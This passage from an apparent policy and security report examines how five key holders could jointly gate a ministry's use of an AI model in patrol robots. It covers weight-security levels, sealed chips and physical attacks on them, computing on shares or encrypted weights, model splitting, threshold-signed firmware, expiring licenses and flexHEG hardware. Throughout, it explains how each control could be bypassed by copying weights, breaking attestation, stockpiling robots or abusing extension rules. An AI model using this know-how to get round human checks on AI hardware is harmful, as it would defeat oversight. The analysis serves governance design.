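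One master key opens all 399 separately encrypted blocks, so encrypting them separately adds less security than it seems to. The server sends that key to the machine that will run the model, and the loading program then keeps the decrypted weights in memory. Some rules are enforced only on the user's machine, where a technician could remove the check but would still need the master key.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the key server is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope. This is reasonable for a company that sells access to a model, since the company runs the server and wants to keep the model from its customers. The interior ministry's case is different because the ministry might run the server itself. A quorum gate could replace the server with the five key holders, so that the master key stays locked until three of them agree. This would give the decision to the right people,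 but the robots would still receive a key that opens the file permanently.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

AI companies face a similar problem, because their staff have to work with plaintext weights every day. In 2024, RAND set out five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable states.

At level 2, researchers may still make copies that nobody tracks individually, as long as every copy meets the security rules. Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, requires the company to keep the weights in a few central places and bars employees from making extra copies for themselves. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network,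 and up to 100 may run their own programs on them with limited output.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the company's model weights has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Her access expires automatically. Anthropic has also begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store weights, though it calls these controls preliminary.

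This arrangement resembles a two-person quorum, but it is designed for a different threat. Both people work for the same company, and its managers could tell them both to agree. Anthropic's promise to stop attackers at this level also excludes insiders who already have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. That limit may be sensible for a company worried about terrorists and criminals, but in the ministry's case, a minister would first look for an accomplice among the engineers with legitimate access.

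Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly aims to limit how many people can access the weights single-handedly. Like RAND, it would have developers do ordinary machine-learning work through interfaces that security staff can harden.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much progress the industry has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. For measures against theft, the scores ranged from zero for xAI and Naver to 74 percent for Amazon, with Anthropic and OpenAI both at 40 percent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders check that their measures were good enough, and each scored 25 percent for it. The scores are based on published policies, so a company with excellent but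 secret security could score badly.

The evidence for 2026 is no clearer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the kind of measures it recommends at its lower levels. Anthropic's new safety policy, the third version, requires the company to publish a roadmap that covers security, among other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the policy makes almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. A government that hired such a company to build its patrol model would have to inspect the security itself or take the company's word for it.

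The 2026 study is mainly about training methods, which are harder to lock up than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A contractor that deleted every copy of the patrol model could therefore train another if it still had the data, the computers and the staff.

Many developers also rent their computers. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the data centers that host them. Anthropic says it requires its partners to have equivalent protections. Even so, each host adds administrators who might be able to reach the weights. The ministry may also have much more influence over a domestic data center than over a foreign AI company.

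All of these measures rely on keeping the weights in a few guarded buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a promising way to monitor a model's use is to keep its weights from leaving a data center and then watch that data center closely. The ministry could keep the weights there only if its robots got their decisions over a radio link. To work without one, the robots have to carry the model themselves, which puts 10,000 copies on the streets.

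### Whose agreement was needed?

There is a simple way to judge a proposal for a quorum gate. One lists every place where plaintext weights have existed, including places that no longer have them, and asks whose agreement a person needed to make a copy there. For the patrol robots, the answers might look like this:

| Place | Who could copy the weights | Whose agreement they needed |
|---|---|---|
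| Training computers and checkpoints | The contractor's engineers and the data center's administrators | Their own managers |
| Testing and fine-tuning machines | Testers, and ministry engineers if they adapt the model themselves | The contractor or the ministry |
| The machine that compresses and encrypts the model | The engineer who runs it | Nobody, if he works alone |
| A patrolling robot's memory | Anyone who controls the robot's software | Three key holders for the unlock, but nobody for a copy made afterwards |
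| The repair workshop | Mechanics | Three key holders if the robot arrives locked, and otherwise only the workshop's manager |
| Backups | System administrators | Often nobody |

The key holders appear in only two of the six rows. If the ministry can get a copy through any of the other four, it can run the model without them, however good the encryption is. A proposal that describes only the encrypted file and the five shares leaves out most of the places where the ministry might get a copy.

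The designers can improve some of the answers. Parliament could hire the contractor, so that the engineers who trained the model would not answer to the minister. The witnesses at a key ceremony could watch the contractor destroy the checkpoints, test copies and backups. They could account for every copy on record but could not rule out one an engineer had made a month earlier. The designers should therefore plan for a stray copy and try to make sure the robots will not run it.

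Encrypting a model after it has been widely used without a lock achieves very little. Suppose a ministry runs its robots unlocked for a year and then, after a scandal, promises to put the same model behind a quorum gate. By then, thousands of robots, several workshops and an unknown number of backups would have held the plaintext, and nobody would have needed the holders' agreement to read it there. The holders would have a real say only over later versions, and only if the ministry needed those versions badly enough to ask.

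## Can a model run without its weights being readable anywhere?

Engineers have four main ways to keep readable weights out of a robot's ordinary working memory. They can confine the decrypted weights to a sealed part of a chip, compute on shares of the weights, compute on encrypted weights, or divide the model so that no single machine holds all of it.

### A sealed area on the chip

A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data on it. For the patrol robots, the ministry would run the chip, its manufacturer would secure it, and the five key holders would control the data key.

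Before the holders release that key, the chip has to show what it is running. Engineers call this attestation.

1. When the sealed area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software inside it. It signs the hash, along with a public key that the sealed area has just created, using a signing key that traces back to the manufacturer.

2. Each holder checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program they have already inspected.

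3. Three holders encrypt their partial results with the new public key and send them to the robot.

4. The sealed area combines the results into the data key and decrypts the weights.

If the hardware works as designed, the ministry never sees the data key, so it cannot save the key for later. The approved program can also erase the weights at midnight. A technician who removes that instruction changes the program's hash, and the holders will notice when the robot next requests the key.

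*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this method in which staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic each had to agree before a sealed Nvidia H100 chip would run a test. The small model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of biology data stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, but only 71 seconds of that was machine time. A ministry that asks for approval once a day could accept a half-hour wait.

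Sealed hardware can run language models on recent servers with little loss of speed if the software is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured software ran 1 to 3 percent slower with it on, standard setups 30 to 40 percent slower, and training on eight chips 10 to 13 percent slower. Nearly all of the loss came from encrypted communication with and between the chips, and the calculations themselves ran as fast as before. Both researchers work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

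There is less evidence for the smaller chips that robots use. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, ran existing models without modification in the sealed area of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for devices in the field. They report that each inference (one run of the model) took 6 percent longer, and that the overhead was 22 percent compared with software adapted to the sealed area by hand. But they tested small image-recognition models, and their sealed area uses the general-purpose processor, not the faster graphics chip (GPU).

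Giving up the GPU can slow a model far more than sealing the processor does. In tests of language models on a server, *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a sealed processor took 14 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while the same processor without sealing took 13 times as long. If a robot normally made five decisions a second, a 14-fold slowdown would leave it with one every 2.8 seconds.

A compromise is to seal only the most sensitive parts of the model and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) did this and took about twice as long as the GPU alone. The weights on the GPU remain readable.

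Designers also have to decide how a robot without a network connection gets the key. Vandenberghe and colleagues burn a secret into the chip's fuses, and the sealed area derives the key from that secret, so their device can start offline. In a quorum gate, this would let the robot run without the holders' approval, because it would always carry its own key. Designers could instead burn a unique private key into each robot and have the holders encrypt their daily partial results for that robot. It would then need a connection only once a day, perhaps while it charges.

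### When the attacker owns the machine

Most customers buy sealed hardware to protect themselves from a cloud company's staff or from hackers, who usually attack through software. In 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) described the most far-reaching attack. SecurityWeek reports that it works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD and also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those protections. A key holder who checks a signed report could therefore still be sending her partial result to a machine that isn't sealed.

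The manufacturers do not consider this a defect they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

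The manufacturers' position makes some sense for servers in guarded buildings. In the ministry's case, though, the suspected attacker owns 10,000 of the machines and has workshops where they can be taken apart. The researchers attacked server chips, so their results do not show that a robot's chip would fail in the same way. But Vandenberghe and colleagues also say that their system is not meant to withstand physical attacks, and they name TEE.fail as an example.

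*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret of one generation of AMD server processors with software alone, without physical access. Attestation depends on secrets like this, and ultimately on the manufacturer's signing keys. The ministry doesn't have to break the chip if the government can compel the manufacturer to sign a false attestation report.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls sealed hardware the only pragmatic way at present to protect a running language model. Cryptographic alternatives don't require trusting a chipmaker, but they are much slower.

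### Computing on shares

In secure multiparty computation, the holders compute on their shares without combining them. The contractor would split every weight into five shares, as a dealer splits a key, and put one share of each weight on each holder's server. The robot would carry no weights. It would send camera data to the servers and get instructions back.

Suppose one weight is 5, and the first three holders have the shares 10, 2 and 15, modulo 17. If the camera reports a brightness of 2, each holder multiplies their share by 2, which gives 3, 4 and 13. With the usual coefficients of 3, −3 and 1, these shares would combine to 9 − 12 + 13 = 10, which is 5 × 2. The holders keep the result split into shares, because anyone who saw the 10 could divide it by 2 and learn the weight.

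The next layer is harder because it multiplies that hidden result by another hidden weight. Multiplying one set of shares by another gives points on a curve of degree 4, which takes five points to determine instead of three. The holders therefore have to exchange messages to return to a curve of degree 2. If only three of them take part, they also need random numbers that somebody prepared earlier. Other common steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, each take several exchanges.

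These exchanges make the method slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, the first system tested on a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes to generate each token (a word or part of one). It used three servers, which were all assumed to follow the protocol. Newer systems run on GPUs, but according to the review, their delays are still orders of magnitude longer than normal.

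Faster chips cannot remove the network delay. *FuseFSS* (2026), which describes a two-server system with one GPU per server, assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds over a long-distance connection. Suppose the robots' model has 32 layers and each layer takes ten exchanges between the servers. The 320 exchanges would take 1.3 seconds even if the calculations took no time. In that time, a robot moving at walking pace would travel about two meters.

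In return, the holders get a lasting veto. The ministry has no data key or weights to save, so if three of the five holders switch off their servers, every robot loses its model at once. The holders could not judge each decision, because 10,000 robots each making one decision a second would send 10,000 requests a second. But they could cut off one district, or stop the whole fleet after seeing the first hour of a patrol. They would still have to trust one another, since any three who pooled their shares could rebuild the model.

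### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. ElGamal encryption allows a limited form of this. In the earlier example modulo 103, the pair (100, 64) was an encryption of 79. Someone who doesn't know the 79 can still double the second number, which gives (100, 25). That pair decrypts to 55, which is 2 × 79 modulo 103.

ElGamal can multiply encrypted numbers this way but cannot add them. A fully homomorphic scheme can do both, which is enough to run a neural network if engineers use approximate formulas for steps such as finding a maximum. Bootstrapping takes the most computing time. Each encrypted number allows only a limited series of multiplications before the computer has to refresh it with this long calculation.

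For the patrol robots, the engineers would encrypt the weights under the holders' joint public key. The ministry could then run the model on its own servers, but it would need three holders to decrypt each result. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes such a scheme, in which the holders can also convert a result so that only a chosen recipient, such as one robot, can read it. Some schemes need every holder for decryption, so a three-of-five gate requires what *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) calls an arbitrary-threshold scheme.

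Researchers have made this kind of encryption much faster since 2025, though it remains far too slow for a robot. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B, a language model about the size of the robots' model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a 128-token prompt to 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs, or 85.3 seconds on one. These times cover only reading the prompt, before the model writes anything.

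Producing an answer takes longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) measured 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, which has about a sixtieth as many weights. It estimates that Llama-3-8B would need 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone. The two figures for Llama-3-8B differ by a factor of more than 15, so the time per token depends heavily on the design.

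All of these systems would need changes before they could serve as a quorum gate, because most of this research hides the user's query, not the model. In Cerium, for example, the server holds the weights in plaintext and the user encrypts the query. That suits a patient who wants a diagnosis without revealing her medical records. For the ministry, it would protect the camera images but leave the weights readable on its own server.

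*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that designers can encrypt the weights instead, and that the choice affects speed. Encrypting them would probably make the robots' model slower than the published figures suggest, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes a step that multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one does not.

Memory could be an even bigger obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes in the form this arithmetic requires, about 7,000 times its usual 16 gigabytes. They reduce such demands about a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in how they encode the readable weights. Encrypted weights look random, so the same method would presumably fail on them.

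The holders would also have to know what they are decrypting, because homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that a server ran the right calculation. The ministry could skip the model and submit some of the encrypted weights as if they were a robot's next instruction. With common settings, one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, so about 244,000 false requests would reveal all 8 billion weights. At one decision a second, the fleet would send that many requests in less than half a minute. Such a gate therefore needs proof that each ciphertext is an output of the model, which would slow it further.

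### Dividing the model into pieces

Neural networks run in stages, so different people can each hold some of them. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer on the input and sends the intermediate result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. Both do ordinary arithmetic at full speed, and neither can run the whole model alone.

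The pieces of a split model are still readable, so someone who has most of them may be able to retrain the rest. Martic and colleagues called this problem model completion and measured how hard it is. They trained two image-recognition networks, reset one layer or a small block of layers to random values, and trained them again on the original data. Full recovery took about 40 percent as much training as the original run, and recovering a somewhat worse model often took much less.

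The number of weights they removed made little difference. The kind of layer and its position mattered more. Models that had learned to play video games were harder to repair, because a damaged model no longer generates useful experience to learn from. One of these models became easier to repair when the researchers let it retrain on recordings made by the intact version. The ministry would have similar recordings from its own patrols. Martic and colleagues also warn that the 40 percent is only an upper limit, since faster methods probably exist.

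Splitting a model among the holders fits a three-of-five rule badly. If each holder had one fifth of the model, any one of them could stop it from running. The designers could copy the padlock arrangement and make ten pieces, each held by three people, so that any three holders have the whole model. But any two would then have nine of the ten pieces and would only have to retrain the missing tenth, whereas two people with Shamir's shares learn nothing about the key.

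A thief could also collect pieces over many years, as with unrefreshed shares of a key. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by regularly changing the pieces without changing what the whole model does. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The two holders pick a random number, say 2. The first holder doubles the 6 to 12 and the second halves the 5 to 2.5, so the stages still multiply by 30 together. Later they do the same with 3 and get 36 and 5/6. A thief who copied the 12 before that change and the 5/6 after it would get 10 instead of 30.

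The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the holders delete each matrix after using it. Long and colleagues tested it on two published language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After 10,000 changes to the pieces, both models performed practically as well as before. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the running time, 0.1 percent to network traffic and 10 percent to GPU memory. When the researchers combined pieces of Llama-3.2-1B from different times, the result performed about as well as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

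The holders could also train a model this way from the start, so that no contractor ever had a complete copy. In tests with GPT-2 models, that added only 1.6 percent to the training time.

The method assumes a large network of volunteers in which most people are honest and no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the computers. A group of five is much easier to corrupt, and holders who conspire at the same time have pieces that fit together. Long and colleagues also describe a way to match old pieces with new ones if the same input passes through the model before and after the pieces change. They consider this impractical and easy to prevent among volunteers. But the ministry supplies the camera images, so it could match the pieces by sending the same image twice, if it had accomplices who recorded the intermediate results.

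The tests ran on a single machine, so they did not measure the delays of a real network. Long and colleagues also warn that some safety checks are impossible because nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model. For example, Parliament's experts could not examine the robots' weights for a hidden response to some signal and could only test how the model behaves.

### What a moving robot could use

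| Method | Speed | What the holders control | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | A few percent slower on good servers, perhaps many times slower on a robot | Which program receives the data key each time | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to its owner |
| Multiparty computation | Minutes per token in the first test of a 7-billion-weight model | Every decision | That no three holders pool their shares |
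| Threshold homomorphic encryption | Tens of seconds or more, even when only the query is secret | Every result they decrypt | That no three holders conspire, and that each result is genuine |
| Split model | Close to normal, plus network delays | Every decision | That retraining a missing piece costs too much |

Splitting is the only method that involves the holders in every decision and comes close to being fast enough for a patrol. Long and colleagues cite an earlier system that spread a model of 70 billion weights over volunteers' computers and produced up to six tokens a second. If the robots' data passed through five servers with a delay of 20 milliseconds at each step, the network would add only a tenth of a second to each decision.

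That speed depends on a good connection, which a robot in a tunnel or a crowded square may not have. The designers might give each robot a smaller backup model to use until the connection returns, so that a radio jammer cannot stop the whole fleet. But if the backup can patrol on its own, the ministry can bypass the holders' veto by switching off the radios and running the whole fleet on it. The backup should therefore be able to do little more than stop the robot safely or walk it back to its depot.

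The holders could also take part only in slower decisions, such as where to send each robot, and leave walking and aiming to the onboard computer. Even multiparty computation might be fast enough for a plan that the ministry needs once a day. But the ministry's own staff could write such a plan by hand, so the holders' refusal would not stop the patrol.

Sealed hardware avoids these problems because a robot can work alone for a day after one approval. It is the most practical choice for robots that must keep moving without a connection, and it would probably stop a thief or an ordinary mechanic. It may only delay the ministry until engineers extract the weights from one chip.

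## Can jointly signed firmware stop AI hardware from running?

If the interior ministry's engineers extract the patrol robots' weights from one sealed chip, they still need robots that will run the copy. The designers can build the robots with chips that start only software the five key holders have signed. To load the copy without the holders' approval, the ministry would need altered software, which the chips would not start. They would not run a substitute model from the internet either.

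A signature check is a yes-or-no test that a technician can remove from an ordinary program. Secure boot protects the check by starting the hardware from code that nobody can change.

### From the fixed code upward

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the process for OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip.

1. When the chip gets power, it can run only a short program in read-only memory, which the factory builds into the chip for good. The chip maker's public keys are in the same memory.

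2. This program reads the second stage from rewritable memory, computes a hash of it and checks the maker's signature on the hash. Until the check succeeds, the hardware treats the second stage as data and will not run it.

3. If the signature is valid, the second stage starts. If not, the chip tries a spare copy, and if that fails too, it does not start.

4. The second stage checks the third in the same way, but against the public keys of the chip's owner. The third stage can then check the operating system, and so on.

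In a patrol robot, this chain would have to continue through the operating system and the control program to the file of weights, because it protects nothing loaded after the checking stops. In Nvidia's Jetson computers, which many robots use, the chip stores a fingerprint of the public keys in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn once and nobody can restore. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* explains that these keys cover the start-up code only as far as the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. A different set of keys covers what follows. If designers gave the holders control of only the fuses, the ministry could still replace the control program.

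The owner's keys in step 4 are another problem, because the ministry owns the robots. The designers would have to put the holders' public key there instead and prevent anyone from replacing it. This goes against industry practice. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared specifications for data-center hardware, requires secure boot to permit a complete transfer of control, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the previous owner signs the new owner's keys, but the chip's maker can do this too. A government that could compel the maker could therefore take over the robots without any shares from the holders.

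### Three signatures or one

Each holder can sign the firmware with their own private key, and the robot must then verify signatures from three of the five people on a list. Alternatively, the holders can jointly produce one threshold signature.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for counting separate signatures:

1. Compute a hash of the new firmware.
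2. Take the signatures one at a time. Skip any signer who is not on the list or whom the program has already counted.
3. Check the signature with that signer's public key. If it is valid for this hash, count the signer.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Without the rule against repeats, the ministry's own official could submit his signature three times.

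| | Three separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | Anyone with the file can see which three people signed | The signature doesn't show who took part, so the holders need their own record |
| Existing chips | The start-up code has to be able to count signatures | Works if the scheme produces a type of signature that the chip already accepts |
| Changing a holder | Every robot needs a new list of public keys | The holders reshare the key, and the robots need no change |
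| A departed holder | Her key stops working on every robot that has the new list | Her old share still works with two others from the same period |
| Quantum-safe signatures | Available now | Still at the proposal stage |

Separate signatures make the holders more accountable. If the robots later shoot at a crowd, parliament can see who approved the firmware. But the minister can also see who did not sign and therefore whom to replace.

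A threshold signature fits existing chips better, although not every scheme works. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* shows that the Jetson Thor accepts RSA signatures and ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature, on the curves P-256 and P-521. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, so the holders could not use it here. The National Security Agency now warns about P-256 and other 256-bit curves. That leaves threshold RSA, which is hard to set up without a dealer, and threshold ECDSA on P-521, whose formula is harder to divide among the holders than Schnorr's.

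A chip can store many keys and still require only one signature. The Jetson Thor has room for 16 keys, and any one of them can sign. If 16 people each held one key and each had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, an attacker would have a 56 percent chance of getting a signature. A gate should therefore fill all 16 places with joint keys, one in use and 15 in reserve. The chip can revoke the first 15, so the holders could replace their key up to 15 times. They would have to create all 16 keys before the factory burns the fuses, because the fuses store a single hash covering the whole set.

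Some chips require firmware to carry two signatures. Nvidia's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* lists two pieces of firmware that need both Nvidia's signature and the device maker's. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, describes a similar check for both the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures in Caliptra, its open design for a security block in data-center chips. The designers of a gate could make the second key a three-of-five joint key. The minister would then need signatures from the manufacturer and three key holders, but the manufacturer could also block an update that all five holders wanted.

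Even cheap hardware can count more than two signatures. *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*, by Tolkachev, presents a working bootloader for an ordinary microcontroller that installs updates from a memory card. Tolkachev acknowledges that on this chip, firmware with enough privileges can change the memory protection, so it could overwrite the bootloader and its list of keys. If the ministry once got three signatures on a malicious update, it would never need another signature. The code that counts signatures and its list of keys therefore have to be stored where approved firmware cannot write.

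### Approval without an end date

Suppose three holders sign version 7 of the robots' firmware and learn a year later that it picks out demonstrators. They can refuse to sign anything else, but their signature on version 7 remains valid, so the ministry can keep using it unless something in the robot expires.

A rollback counter solves part of this problem. Each firmware version carries a number, and the chip rejects any version whose number is lower than its counter. Because the counter is made of fuses, it can go up but never down. Once a robot has installed version 8 and raised its counter, nobody can reinstall version 7. The CHIPS Alliance sets aside 128 bits for this counter in Caliptra, enough for 128 steps if each step burns one fuse.

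But the ministry can decline to install version 8. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, warns that one flawed release can remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. Revoking a key has the same limitation. OpenTitan's maker can invalidate a compromised key in chips it makes from then on, but chips already sold will still accept that key.

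The remedy is a license, a short signed file the chip needs to keep working. In Petrie's design, the license names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip checks the signature, makes sure the serial number is higher than any it has used, records that number permanently and starts counting down. At zero it halts until it gets another license. His example allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

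A license can also force an update. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license state the lowest firmware version it covers. If the next license requires version 8, a robot still running version 7 stops when its current license ends.

### The patrol robots on a 30-day license

Suppose the holders license all 10,000 robots for June. On June 10 the robots fire on a crowd, and three holders decide not to sign again. The robots can keep patrolling for another 20 days, and they stop when the license expires at the end of the month.

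If the licenses instead expire on different days, the ministry loses about 333 robots a day from the first day, and so loses half the fleet after 15 days and all of it after 30. This gradual loss puts pressure on the minister sooner, but it leaves him with some robots for the full 30 days.

A monthly license is too slow to stop a coup. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow lasted three days. A minister who acted just after a renewal would have a month to arrest the key holders and replace them with his own. The monthly license is better suited to preventing long-term misuse and stopping the ministry from keeping an old firmware version indefinitely. The holders would still need signed daily permissions to control individual deployments.

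A 30-day license can also last longer than 30 days if the robots count only the hours they operate. Robots that patrol for eight hours a day would take 90 days to use up 720 hours. The ministry could also leave 2,000 robots switched off in a warehouse and bring them out after the holders have refused. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old license before they issue a new one.

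A license with a calendar date avoids this stockpiling. It also removes the need to record used licenses, since using one twice gains nothing. Recording them could be difficult, because a robot would use 243 monthly licenses over 20 years, and Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for the record. But a dated license needs a clock that keeps running when the robot is off and that the ministry cannot set back.

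The designers must also decide what an expired robot does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down at expiry or continue at reduced capacity. A patrol robot could disable its trigger mechanism but keep enough capacity to walk back to its depot.

### What encrypting the firmware adds

Signatures and encryption stop different kinds of bypass. A signature check blocks unapproved software but leaves the approved firmware readable, so an engineer could copy it to a replacement board that doesn't check signatures. Encrypting the firmware prevents this as long as the engineer cannot get the data key without the key holders.

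Encryption also helps if the signature check fails. Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed electrical disturbance can make some chips accept an invalid signature. Such a chip would then run whatever the attacker supplied, but it still could not read encrypted firmware without the data key.

NVIDIA lets device makers encrypt the bootloader on some Jetson chips with a key stored in the chip. This hides the code from a thief, but the robot can decrypt its own bootloader whenever someone switches it on, so the key holders have no say in whether it runs.

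### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The fullest proposal for putting AI chips under joint control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions that pass, and can block work that breaks its rules. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

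The proposal is mainly for data centers. States that distrust each other could use it to prove, for example, that none of them is training a model above an agreed size. The rules are in firmware, so whoever can approve firmware can change them. A group of states could share that power under the *k*-of-*n* check described above.

Petrie and Aarne would allow different majorities for different changes. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might take fewer votes. An update could also change who votes and how many votes future updates need. Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, calls this "a quorum to change the quorum" in *flexHEG*. He wants this feature so that one country or a few could start the system and admit others later without making new chips.

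This flexibility is dangerous unless changing the voting rules requires at least as many holders as any decision the rules protect. Suppose the ministry's gate requires four holders to approve a new model but only three to change the voting rules. Three holders could then lower the threshold for new models to three and approve the model themselves.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic version for treaties. All the approvers, probably major powers or blocs, must sign each update. An update lasts perhaps three months, after which the chip locks down. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one, so no single state can threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

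The extension rule creates a loophole. All the approvers could sign a stricter update, and then a few of them could secretly extend the old one for chips in a hidden data center. Those chips could not detect that a newer version exists. In the ministry's gate, three friendly holders could do the same after four had agreed on stricter firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for extensions, having chips prove which version they run, or keeping the approvers' keys in devices that will not sign two conflicting versions.

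They also consider having an expired chip revert to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking down. The baseline would guarantee that chip owners could always run small computations. This suits a treaty about giant training runs, but the patrol robots' model is small enough to run on one onboard computer, so a baseline written for data centers might well permit what the key holders had refused. If the baseline had a flaw, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

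A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie's version only lets them loosen, which protects chip owners from new restrictions. Dalrymple similarly wants updates that permanently limit what later policies can forbid. Key holders who want to restrain a minister need a ratchet that only tightens. For example, the chip could store the required number of approvals in fuses, so that the number can rise from three to four but never fall.

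Such a ratchet would be simple to build, but a mistake would be permanent. If the holders ever raised the number to five, any one of them could block everything, and no later vote could undo it.

### What exists in late 2026

No finished flexHEG device appears to be public. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, which is only one of the necessary parts. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

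More recent publications still describe the full system as a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that putting enforcement in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that sealed processors can already govern smaller models, but that the largest ones need better protection on GPUs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires that chips holding protected weights run only authorized, signed code. It is a specification for AI companies to meet and doesn't give outsiders a vote.

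Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a way to avoid the single point of failure. A chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each of which would check licenses independently and perform a minor but essential task, such as routing data. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the tasks they perform. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

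This comes close to an integral lock, but it is still only a design on paper. It is aimed mainly at a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars. A state with physical access to the chips, such as the ministry, is a more ambitious case.

The design would also be awkward for robots. Each block starts at zero when the power comes on, then needs a license for a random number it generates. With 1,000 blocks in each of 10,000 robots, the holders would have to sign ten million licenses per renewal. At 64 signatures a second, the rate measured for a small FROST group, that would take 43 hours. The designers would need a way for one signature to cover many blocks.

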